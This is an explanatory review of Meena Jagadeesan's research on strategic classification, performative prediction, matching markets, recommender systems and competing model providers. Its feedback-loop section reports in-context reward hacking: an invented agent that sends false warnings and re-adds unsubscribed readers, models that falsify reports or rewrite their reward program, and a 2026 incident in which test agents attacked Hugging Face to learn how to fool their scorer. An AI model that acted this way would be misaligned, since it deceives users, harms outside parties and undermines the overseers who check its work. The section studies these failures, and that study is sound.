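# Meena Jagadeesan on in-context reward hacking and incentives in machine learning

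## Career, central question and early work on people who respond to algorithms

Meena Jagadeesan is a computer scientist whose research combines machine learning and economics. She studies what happens when people and organisations adapt to a model after its release: applicants who polish their data to pass an automated test, creators who make videos to please a recommender system, and companies that compete to offer the best language model. She has also worked on in-context reward hacking, in which a deployed language model pursues an objective through repeated feedback and causes harmful side effects.

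The University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page lists Meena Jagadeesan as an assistant professor of computer and information science, and Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, Sanmi Koyejo's laboratory, lists her among its postdocs. She did her PhD at UC Berkeley under Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt. Before that, according to her homepage, she took a bachelor's and a master's degree at Harvard in computer science, mathematics and statistics, with Jelani Nelson as her adviser. Her undergraduate thesis was a theoretical study of Johnson–Lindenstrauss transforms, which reduce the number of dimensions in data while nearly preserving the distances between points. She was already interested in markets too, and in 2018 she published a paper on matching markets with Alexander Wei, who later worked with her on the same subject at Berkeley.

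Jagadeesan's central question is why a model that looks good in isolation can produce bad results among people and firms with their own incentives. The plainest statement of it is in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement of her April 2025 talk, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents* (2025). In the talk, she answers that researchers should trace such results to both those incentives and the way developers train the models.

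In an invented example of what she means, two restaurants compete for the same diners, and a review site ranks them with an algorithm that worked very well on past, honest reviews. Together the restaurants earn 10 a week, and either can buy fake reviews for 2. If neither buys, or both do, they split the earnings evenly. If only one buys, it takes 8 and leaves 2 for its rival. Each restaurant has an incentive to buy whatever its rival does, because buying nets it 6 instead of 5 if the rival is honest, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival also buys. Both therefore buy, and neither can gain by stopping alone, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Social welfare, the total benefit to everyone involved, falls because the restaurants' joint earnings drop from 10 to 6 and diners get worse rankings. The site's engineers tested their algorithm properly, but on data from before the restaurants had a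 reason to cheat.

### People who change to suit a classifier

Computer scientists call the simplest version of this problem strategic classification. An organisation accepts or rejects people, and people change their features to get accepted. In the standard model, each person knows the decision rule exactly and responds to it perfectly. Someone with features $x$ picks new features $x'$ to maximise $\gamma f_\theta(x') - c(x, x')$, where $f_\theta(x')$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $\gamma$ is the value of acceptance and $c$ is the cost of the change. The classifier's settings are $\theta$, which in the simplest case is a cutoff.

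Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620, a loan is worth 30 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. An applicant with a score of 600 pays 20 to reach the cutoff. An applicant with 580 would have to pay 40, which is more than the loan is worth, and so leaves the score alone. Everyone who starts between 590 and 619 moves to exactly 620, so a chart of scores should show a spike at the cutoff and a gap just below it.

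In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) collected evidence that real data rarely show such a jump at a cutoff. (Economists use "microfoundations" to mean the assumptions about individuals that support a theory of the whole population.) American FICO credit scores from 2003 follow a smooth curve, although many lenders then used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a strong reason to fake their way past the rounding points, but the ratings show no significant jump there. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but teachers had caused this by nudging scores upward while grading, and the jumps disappeared after a grading reform in 2012.

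A smooth curve is weak evidence on its own, since it could also mean that hardly anyone was trying to game the cutoff, or that lenders considered other things too. A field experiment in Kenya by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They built an app that imitated a digital lender and paid participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the exact formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction. All the participants had a reward to aim for, and one group had full information, but they still did not behave as the standard model predicts.

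The usual changes to the model do not help much. Letting the difficulty of moving vary between people changes who moves but not where they stop. If people respond only approximately, they can overshoot the cutoff but never fall short of it, so the stretch below it stays empty.

The standard model also gives odd results about retraining. A classifier is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that results from using it, so an organisation that retrains on fresh data has no reason to change it. Stable cutoffs exist if everyone games perfectly, but Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that they no longer exist once any fraction of people, chosen at random, never change their features. The few people who do not game are the only ones left in the otherwise empty stretch just below a high cutoff. Most of them deserve acceptance, so retraining lowers the cutoff to let them in. Most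 people who then climb to the lower cutoff are ones the bank should reject, so retraining raises it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the cutoff swung back and forth substantially when only about 1 percent were non-strategic.

Their third objection concerns fairness to the people being judged. An organisation that expects gaming can set its cutoff in advance to allow for it. In a simple setting with one feature, they compared all models in which people never put in more effort or expense than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the cutoff falls. Among these, the standard model leads to the highest cutoff and therefore the largest social burden, which is the average effort or expense a deserving applicant needs to be accepted. They conclude that a decision-maker with several plausible models of behaviour should not pick the one that is hardest on the population. This moral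 conclusion does not follow from the theorem, and a bank could reply that it wants the most accurate model, whatever the burden. But that would justify the standard model only if people game perfectly, and the Kenyan participants did not.

In their replacement, which they call noisy response, each person still responds as well as possible, but to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, $\theta + \eta$ instead of $\theta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For example, one applicant might believe the bank's cutoff is 612 and stop short, while another believes it is 631 and overshoots. The spike and the gap blur into a smooth curve, stable cutoffs exist again even when some people never game, and the best cutoff imposes a lower burden. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the model reduces to the old one. They add the noise to the perceived rule rather than to the response because random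 responses could have people spending more than a loan is worth.

An organisation could estimate $\sigma$ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without trying out bad classifiers on the public. But the bell-shaped noise is a convenient choice, and the support for noisy response comes from theorems and simulated populations. The Kenyan data are evidence against the old model, but they do not show that the new one fits. Both models also simplify by assuming that people never change what they deserve by changing their features. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, notes that the same behaviour can be an attempt at self-improvement. For example, a student who studies harder to pass an exam has responded strategically and has also learned something.

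### What each deployment reveals

Strategic classification is one case of performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the behaviour or data it aims to predict. Traffic forecasts are the stock example. An app announces that a road is clear, drivers take it, and the road fills up. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out the general theory in 2020. In place of a story about individuals they used a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the data that would appear if someone deployed it. The performative risk of a model is its average error on its own data:

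$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$. Nobody knows the map in advance, so the learner has to deploy models to find out how people react. Regret is the total extra risk over a series of deployments, compared with using the best model throughout.

This looks like a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, pointed out that the learner gets far more information than the gambler. After deploying a model $\theta$, the learner has a sample of the resulting data and can evaluate any other model $\theta'$ on it. Only how the data would have shifted under $\theta'$ remains unknown. If the data shift by at most $\epsilon$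 per unit of change in the model, and the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the data, then the true risk of $\theta'$ lies within $L_z \epsilon \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$ of its risk on that sample.

Suppose a deployed model A has a risk of 0.20. Model B scores 0.45 on A's data, and the two models are similar enough that the shift in data from deploying B instead could change that score by at most 0.10. B's true risk must then lie between 0.35 and 0.55. Even the lower figure is worse than A's risk, so the learner can rule out B without exposing anyone to it. A bandit algorithm that recorded only A's score could conclude nothing about B without an extra assumption about how fast the loss changes from one model to the next.

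The algorithm in the paper applies this reasoning in phases. It spreads a grid of candidates over the models still in play, deploys them in random order, strikes out every model whose best possible risk is worse than the worst case for the leader, and then repeats with a finer grid. After $T$ deployments its regret is at most of order

$$T^{1/2} + (\epsilon L_z)^{d/(d+2)}\; T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how large the set of nearly optimal models is. The second term is the price of people's reactions. If nobody reacts, $\epsilon$ is zero, the term disappears, and a single deployment teaches the learner everything except what a larger sample would add. How jumpy the loss is as a function of the model does not enter the bound directly, which is the main gain over a standard bandit method.

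The guarantee requires a known limit on how strongly people react, because the algorithm takes $\epsilon$ and $L_z$ as inputs. The data must also depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones, which is doubtful for drivers who have learned to distrust an app. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that their argument also works for any bounded loss if the whole distribution of data changes gradually with the model. This is the most important condition, and the noisy responses in the earlier paper satisfy it. The change is more gradual when people's idea of the rule is noisier.

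### Performative power

If a model can change people's behaviour, the company that runs it has a kind of power over them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a number. They had competition law in mind. Regulators usually begin by defining a market and then look at prices or market shares, and both steps go badly with platforms that charge users nothing and serve several groups at once. The three authors ask how far a firm could move its participants by changing its algorithm:

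$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(z_f(u),\, z(u)\big)$$

Under each algorithm $f$ that the firm could deploy, a participant $u$ would produce data $z_f(u)$ instead of their present data $z(u)$. $P$ is the average distance between the two over all $n$ participants, for the algorithm that makes this average largest. Whoever measures $P$ chooses which participants and data to count. For a video platform, the participants could be creators and the data the length and style of their videos, or the participants could be viewers and the data the hours they spend on radical content.

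A firm can make its predictions come true in two ways. It can learn, by fitting its model to people as they are, or steer, by pushing people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm which only learns does at most $4 L_z P$ worse than one which also steers, where $P$ is the firm's power. A firm with little power may therefore as well stick to ordinary machine learning.

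The bank example shows how steering can hurt applicants. Suppose 620 is the right cutoff for honest scores. Applicants will spend up to 30 to qualify, enough to raise a score by 30 points, so a monopoly bank that anticipates gaming sets the cutoff at 650. Exactly the people with honest scores of at least 620 can reach it, and the bank sorts applicants as accurately as if nobody gamed. But someone with an honest score of 620 spends 30 to get a loan worth 30 and gains nothing overall. If a nearby credit union offers the same people something worth 20, they will spend only 10 to qualify at the bank, and its best cutoff drops to 630. A firm's power in this model depends on how much better its service is than the alternative. That power is greatest when the firm can set a separate rule for each person, because a single cutoff cannot make everyone spend as much as they are willing to.

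If two competing firms offer interchangeable services and people always pick the better offer, each firm has a performative power of exactly zero at a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Both have already lowered their cutoffs as far as they can without losing money, and a firm that raised its own would only send applicants to its rival. This resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of the same good are enough to drive the price down to cost. Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. If people stayed on one platform out of habit, that platform's firm would regain some power, and firms that collude can pool their power and steer people as a monopolist would.

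Hardt and colleagues used a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam to show that an outsider can measure power. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21 percent rise over the second slot's average of about 0.023. A search engine can swap two ads, so its performative power is at least 0.0048, provided that the ads one person sees do not affect what another clicks on. Hardt and colleagues call this a substantial ability to shape clicks. It is substantial relative to the baseline but tiny on the scale of their own definition, where the distance can be as large as 2, mostly because people rarely click on ads. The definition does not specify which comparison a regulator should use.

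The measure also doesn't show whether the steering hurts anyone. The paper treats power and harm as separate and proposes the measure as a way to flag markets that deserve a closer look. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Performativity in machine learning* page describes later work on measurement that uses both observational data and experiments.

### Learning whom to match

Ride-hailing and freelance platforms face a different problem, because their participants can leave and deal with each other elsewhere. Such a platform pairs customers with providers and sets the payments between them. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik worked out in 1971 that this kind of arrangement is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no customer and provider could both do better by making their own deal. They assumed that everyone's preferences are known, but a real platform has to learn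 them from ratings and other noisy signals, and some of its matches will be wrong while it learns.

In *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021) asked how far a market outcome is from being stable, and gave an example with three people. A customer, Charlene, values a job at 9 if Percy does it and at 12 if Quinn does. The work costs Percy 5 and Quinn 10. Charlene and Percy together create a surplus of 4, while Charlene and Quinn create only 2, so a stable outcome must pair Charlene with Percy, at a price between 5 and 7. If the platform underestimates Quinn's costs and pairs Quinn with Charlene at a price of 11, Charlene gains 1 and Percy gains 0, although together they could have gained 4.

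The gap of 3 is called the Subset Instability. For any group of participants, one can take the most they could gain by matching among themselves and subtract what they get now. Subset Instability is the largest such difference over all groups. It equals the smallest total subsidy that would persuade everyone to stay, which here is 3, for example 2 to Charlene and 1 to Percy. Earlier work used the loss in total welfare, which here is 2, but that measure overlooks payments. If the platform makes the right match but charges Charlene 9, no welfare is lost, yet Charlene gains nothing and could do better by leaving with Quinn. The Subset Instability in that case is 2.

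The platform uses an optimistic learning method. It keeps a range of plausible values for each possible pair, assumes the true value is at the top of the range, and computes the matching and payments that would be stable under that assumption. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the instability of the result is at most the combined width of the ranges for the matched pairs. Large errors therefore occur only when those ranges are wide, and matching the pairs provides the missing information about them.

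How quickly the platform learns depends on how much people have in common. Let $N$ people all take part in each of $T$ rounds. If their preferences have no pattern, the total instability grows like $N^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Instability per person therefore rises with the size of the market. If people fall into a fixed number of types, the total grows only like $\sqrt{NT}$, because a match between two people gives the platform information about everyone like them. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the optimistic approach to markets where matched partners play a zero-sum game with each other.

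All of this relies on honest feedback. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that they leave out strategic reports for simplicity, and treat ratings as noisy but unbiased. Applicants like those in the strategic classification papers would not give honest feedback. A driver who gives low ratings to short trips, hoping to get longer ones, would mislead the algorithm, and the bounds on instability would no longer hold.

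## Feedback loops: language models, content creators and users

Jagadeesan's early papers are about people who adapt to an algorithm. A language model can also adapt while in use, because it reads the results of its earlier actions before it chooses the next one. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt argued that a model can optimise an objective in this way and cause harmful side effects, for example when an agent seeks engagement on Twitter. They argued that the model can do this by refining either its outputs or its policy, meaning the way it chooses actions, and that neither larger models nor better prompts remove the problem. This account of the paper is second-hand and based on short excerpts, so it leaves out the experiments.

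### Reward hacking without retraining

Suppose a garden centre has an agent write its weekly newsletter and tells it to get more clicks. In the first issue, the agent announces that tulip bulbs are in stock and gets 40 clicks. Seeing this, it tries "Last chance for tulips" and gets 70. By the fifth week it is falsely warning readers about a fungus that will kill their gardens, and it gets 200. So far the agent has refined its outputs. Then the mailing service refuses to send the newsletter to people who have unsubscribed. The agent finds that it can enter them again as new customers and does so every week from then on, so it has now refined its policy too.

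The model's behaviour changed without retraining because its context, the text it reads before it responds, now included a record of past issues and their clicks. If someone deleted the record, the agent would probably go back to announcing tulips. A safety test that consisted of a single newsletter request would not reveal the problem. By contrast, when a model learns reward hacking in training, its weights change, so every later copy starts out with the habit.

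It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a reward hack arose in training or in use. In an experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models were trained on number puzzles with a prompt that described how they could override the checking program so that it always reported success. They used this loophole nearly every time. After training, the cheating almost disappeared when the description was removed from the prompt. Training had rewarded the cheating, but it still depended on the context. To show that a hack arose in use, one has to know how the model behaved before it got any feedback, and preferably what its training rewarded.

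### Experiments with repeated feedback

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured that starting point. In one task, a user asks a model to confirm that everything on a checklist was completed before an expensive experiment began. Some items were not, including some that were the model's own job. An honest report scores −1 and a false one scores 1. The model's weights stay fixed, but after a low score it sees the number, is told to reflect on how to do better, and tries again with its earlier attempts in its context.

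OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts without this feedback, but it cheated in 2 percent of 512 runs with it. Extra attempts alone can't explain the increase. Zero cases in 10,000 suggests that the chance of cheating is at most about 1 in 3,000 per attempt, so ten independent attempts would produce a cheat less than 0.4 percent of the time. For the three other OpenAI models tested, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 percent. The more capable models generally found the cheat more often and in fewer rounds, which fits the claim that scale does not remove the problem.

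However, the model cannot get a high score honestly on this task, and the feedback in effect marks honesty as a mistake. The 97 percent therefore measures what such feedback can bring out, not how often models cheat in ordinary use. Some attempts were also less sinister than their scores would indicate, such as when the model tried to finish the missing items itself although the user had said it was too late. Reflection alone never led a model to the most extreme cheat in the set, rewriting the program that calculated its reward.

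Strategies a model finds in context can also end up in its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring answers to a series of such tasks, comparing answers from single attempts with answers found through reflection under the same budget of output tokens. In two of three runs with reflection, the resulting model sometimes rewrote its own reward program, even though it now had only one attempt and no feedback. Models trained on single-attempt answers never did this, but two of those three runs stopped early because they produced too few successful cheats to train on. McKee-Reid and colleagues warn that the experiment is too small to support conclusions about commercial training.

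Those models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) reports considerable in-context reward hacking in programming even among the latest models it tested. The models revised their code in response to test cases that they could not edit, some of which were wrong. If a faulty test expects a sorting program to leave one list unsorted, for example, a model might add a special case for that list and pass. This setting is more natural than the checklist, since real tests often contain mistakes. But it's less clear that the model is doing anything wrong, because a programmer who writes a test usually wants the code to pass it. It would be better for the model to point out that the test conflicts with the task.

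The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also stretches the term to cover loops in which one model both writes and judges an answer, and learns to produce answers that it rates highly. Such a loop can raise the model's own scores without affecting anyone outside it, whereas the newsletter agent acts on real subscribers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in simple grid-based games, concludes that reward hacking results from capable models optimising a stand-in for the real goal, rather than from particular training choices. If so, it should occur both in training and in use.

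### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, were leaving each other messages in a shared software store. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way.

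Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts for cheating, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags.

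Much of this looks like in-context reward hacking. The agents were taking a test, so their weights stayed fixed while their plans changed over several days. While pursuing a score, they harmed a company that had nothing to do with their task. Their messages also created a feedback loop, since each post changed what other agents read and did next. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents on the message board quickly joined in.

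The main difference from the checklist experiment is that an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't see its score and try again. It acted on a wrong guess about the scorer. Training also contributed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common.

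The incident therefore probably had two causes. Training made the agents inclined to look for ways around a scorer, and what they read during the test turned this inclination into an attack on Hugging Face. Repeating the test without the message board, and with a version of the model from before the reinforcement, could show how much each cause contributed. Wijk and colleagues could do neither, because they had no access to the main model and their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

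### What creators choose to make

Human creators also adjust their work to a score, and they have rivals who are doing the same. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, asked when this competition leads creators to make different kinds of content, and when they all make the same kind. In their model, each user $i$ has a list of tastes $u_i$, such as how much they like drama and comedy. Each creator picks one item $p$, with an amount of each ingredient. The item's value to the user is the inner product $\langle u_i, p\rangle$, which multiplies each taste by the matching ingredient and adds up the results. The platform shows each user the item that they value most. A creator's profit is

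$$\text{number of users won} - \lVert p \rVert^{\beta}$$

The length of the list, $\lVert p \rVert$, represents quality, and its direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries, represents genre. The exponent $\beta$, which is at least 1, determines how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose one viewer likes only drama and another only comedy, and length has its ordinary geometric meaning. A film with one unit of drama costs 1. A film with one unit of each has length $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the mixed film costs about 1.41, so a creator can reach twice the audience for less than twice the cost. If $\beta$ is 4, it costs 4, so fully pleasing both viewers takes four times the cost for only twice the audience.

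The exact condition compares one compromise item with a mixture of several. Let $S$ be the set of all combinations of user values that a creator can achieve with an item of length at most 1. Raise every value to the power $\beta$ to get $S^\beta$, and let $\bar S^\beta$ also include all averages of points in $S^\beta$. An equilibrium with a single genre exists if and only if

$$\max_{y \in S^\beta} \prod_i y_i \;=\; \max_{y \in \bar S^\beta} \prod_i y_i$$

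For the two viewers and $\beta = 4$, the best compromise film gives each a value of $1/\sqrt{2}$, which becomes 1/4 when raised to the fourth power. The product is 1/16. The average of a pure drama, $(1, 0)$, and a pure comedy, $(0, 1)$, is $(1/2, 1/2)$, with a product of 1/4. Averaging does better, so creators specialise. With $\beta = 2$ both products are 1/4, and this is exactly where the change happens. For two equally large groups whose tastes are at an angle $\theta$, the threshold is

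$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

At 90 degrees the threshold is 2, and at 60 degrees it is 4. If everyone has the same tastes, creators don't specialise, however steeply costs rise. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold.

No creator can settle on a single item. If two creators tie, either can win more users by raising quality slightly, and if nobody ties, a winner can save money by lowering it. In equilibrium they therefore choose at random from a range of items, and Jagadeesan and colleagues call this specialisation when the range contains more than one genre. Specialisation in this sense need not mean niche content. With two creators, the two viewers above and $\beta$ greater than 2, creators choose among all possible mixtures of drama and comedy, and mixtures near half and half are the most likely. They split into pure drama and pure comedy only in the limit of infinitely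 many creators.

Specialisation also weakens competition. In a single-genre equilibrium, creators spend so much on quality that their expected profit is zero. When the two creators serving the two viewers specialise, each earns an expected profit of $1 - 2/\beta$. At $\beta = 4$, each wins one viewer on average, spends 1/2 and keeps 1/2. Viewers get more variety but creators invest less in quality, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether viewers gain overall.

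They also estimated the threshold for the tastes in MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. The threshold generally fell as they described tastes with more dimensions, so a platform could encourage specialisation by using a more detailed model of its users. The ratings only show what viewers like, so they had to assume the costs of making films, and they did not test whether real film-makers behave as the model predicts. The model also assumes that every creator has the same costs and that the platform knows exactly what people like.

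### Clickbait and quality

Real platforms can't observe how much people value a video, so they often rank by engagement, such as clicks or watch time. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, studied what creators do in response. A creator chooses an amount of quality $q$ and an amount of gaming tricks $g$, such as sensational headlines. In their simplest example,

$$\text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{creator's cost} = q + \gamma g$$

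Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, $\alpha$ is the benefit of content made with no effort, and $\gamma < 1$ is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that leaves them no worse off than if they had ignored it. The creator gains 1 for each user who is shown their item.

Tricks take less effort than quality to raise engagement, so a creator adds as many as the user will tolerate. A creator who adds more tricks must also add more quality to keep the user from leaving. If $t$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, an item with two units of tricks needs one unit of quality, and an item with three units of tricks needs two. Therefore, if users are all alike and tricks take some effort, items with more tricks never have lower quality than items with fewer.

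Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey where 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured a tweet's use of tricks by its author's anger, and its quality by its number of favourites. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was close to zero. This is weak support for the theory, because a favourite is itself a form of engagement. If anger makes people favourite tweets, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

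One of the paper's theorems is that, when users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort. A creator will put in at most 1 unit of effort to win a user for certain. Suppose $t$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, so that each unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to offset it. If tricks take no effort, the creator can put all of that effort into quality and produce one unit. If tricks take half as much effort as quality, each unit of quality comes with an extra 1/2 unit of effort on tricks, and the creator produces only 2/3 of a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them.

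But users may not benefit from higher quality. When tricks take no effort, creators add them until they cancel out the whole benefit of the quality, and users gain nothing from the platform. Random recommendations can be better for users because they give creators no reason to compete. If $\alpha$ is 1, creators then make no effort and use no tricks, and each user gets a benefit of 1. When users are alike, engagement ranking is strictly worse for them than random recommendations whenever $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system.

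Differences between users change some of these results. In a version of the model based on watch time with two types of user, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for users than random recommendations. It can be better when the two types have fairly similar tolerance for tricks. When there are many types with widely different tolerance, each creator aims at a small group and invests little. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, so even a platform that cares only about advertising revenue might have reason to reward quality. It would first need a way to measure quality, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest occasional feedback from users.

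### The case for mathematical models

These results depend on how people respond to an algorithm, which developers usually leave out. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Jagadeesan co-wrote, argues that researchers should model this response mathematically. It proposes models in which the AI system and each user have an internal state, and the outputs of one become the inputs of the other. These models follow individuals, whereas performative prediction describes how a whole population's data shift.

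Their example is a viewer whose attention span $x$ depends on the quality $y$ of the videos that a platform recommends:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + y_t, \qquad \text{watch time}_t = y_t\,x_t$$

If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then cuts quality to 0.5 to save money, watch time falls at once to 1. Attention then shrinks to 1.5, then 1.25, and eventually 1, which brings watch time down to 0.5. A short experiment would show watch time falling by half, but in the long run it would fall by three quarters, so a developer who treated attention as fixed would underestimate the loss by a third.

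Dean and colleagues give four uses for such models: building simulators, monitoring real interactions, anticipating effects on society, and finding ways to control those effects. Each use requires a different kind of model. A simulator must specify every reaction, while monitoring needs measurable quantities, as in the Kenyan experiment on people who gamed a lending app. For anticipating effects, they recommend simple models that isolate the main cause.

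The two papers on creators are mostly of this last kind, and the clickbait results show the weakness of relying on such work. Whether engagement ranking is worse than chance depends on $\alpha$ and on how much users differ, and neither can be derived from theory for a real platform. Dean and colleagues found the same imbalance across research on recommender systems: most work tries to anticipate or control effects, and little measures them. They also found that researchers mostly model viewers and creators separately. Both papers on creators, for example, assume that viewers' tastes stay the same whatever they watch.

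## How competition between model providers can leave users worse off

Companies that offer machine learning models compete for users. Larger models trained on more data generally make fewer errors, but Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* that improvements can leave users worse off when several providers compete. As their models improve, the providers can become so alike that more users end up with a wrong prediction.

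In their model, each user has features $x$ that the providers can see and a true label $y$ that they have to predict. Each provider chooses a predictor, which assigns a label to every $x$, and tries to win as many users as possible. Users go to a provider that predicts their label correctly, and pick at random if several do or none does. Bayes risk is the lowest error rate a single provider could reach from $x$. Social loss is the average error users experience after choosing among providers, so lower social loss means higher social welfare. When models improve, $x$ becomes more informative for every provider at once. This could happen if several companies fine-tune the same pretrained model and a better version comes out.

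### Three providers and two labels

As a concrete version of the paper's example, suppose three music services each recommend either rock or jazz, and 60 percent of listeners want rock while the rest want jazz. At first the services know nothing about individual listeners, so each has to recommend the same genre to everyone. A single service would do best to recommend rock, which is wrong for 40 percent of listeners, so the Bayes risk is 0.4.

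If all three services recommend rock, each gets a third of the listeners. A service that switches to jazz wins all the jazz fans, who are 40 percent of listeners, and leaves the other two with 30 percent each. Neither would gain by switching too, because it would then split the jazz fans and get only 20 percent. One service recommending jazz and two recommending rock is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and social loss is 0 because every listener can find a service that suits them.

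Now suppose the services learn to tell younger listeners from older ones, and the two groups are equally large. Among younger listeners, 60 percent want jazz and the rest want rock. Among older listeners, 80 percent want rock and the rest want jazz. A single service would now be wrong for 40 percent of the younger group and 20 percent of the older one, so Bayes risk falls to 0.3.

The younger group is still split 60/40, so two services recommend jazz to it, one recommends rock, and every younger listener can get the genre they prefer. But all three recommend rock to the older group, because each gets a third of older listeners that way and would get only 20 percent by switching to jazz. No service suits the older jazz fans, who make up 10 percent of all listeners, so social loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

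Earlier research on "algorithmic monoculture" assumed that firms share an algorithm or its components from the start. Here the services can differ, but competition leads them to make the same recommendation to older listeners.

### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any two labels and any number $m$ of equal providers. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the share of users with features $x$ who have the less common label. If every provider predicts the common label, each gets $1/m$ of these users, while a provider that predicts the other label gets $\alpha(x)$. Some provider will therefore serve the minority if $\alpha(x)$ is above $1/m$, and none will if it is below. The social loss is

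$$\mathrm{SL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\alpha(x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\alpha(x) < 1/m]\,\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $\alpha(x)$ is below $1/m$ and 0 otherwise. Bayes risk is the average of $\alpha(x)$ over everyone, so social loss is the same average with the larger minorities left out.

With three providers, a group's error rate jumps from zero to 32 percent when its minority shrinks from 35 to 32 percent. With ten providers, the error rate doesn't jump until the minority shrinks to 10 percent, and it rises to at most 10 percent. More competition therefore makes the harm smaller and delays it until the models are more accurate. When there are more than two labels, at least one of the $m$ providers serves each label that more than $1/m$ of a group needs, but none serves labels that are much rarer.

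The formula also shows that social loss never exceeds Bayes risk. In the example, listeners are still better off with three competing services, where social loss is 0.1, than with the most accurate monopolist, where it is 0.3. Users are worse off only compared with the same competitive market when its models were weaker.

### Simulations with images

The formula assumes that providers can choose any predictor and that users choose without error. Jagadeesan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations with CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Each of 50,000 photos represented a user, and providers had to predict the photo's class. The features came from five networks pretrained on a larger image collection: AlexNet, VGG16 and three sizes of ResNet. Three to eight providers each fitted a linear predictor to these features, and took turns adjusting their predictors to win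 more users until their market shares barely changed.

In one task, the providers separated cats, deer, dogs and frogs from everything else. With five or eight providers, users got better results from AlexNet's features than from ResNet50's, although AlexNet's Bayes risk was higher. With three or four providers, ResNet50's features gave better results. When providers predicted all ten classes, ResNet18 gave users better results than VGG16 for every number of providers tested, although ResNet18's Bayes risk was substantially higher.

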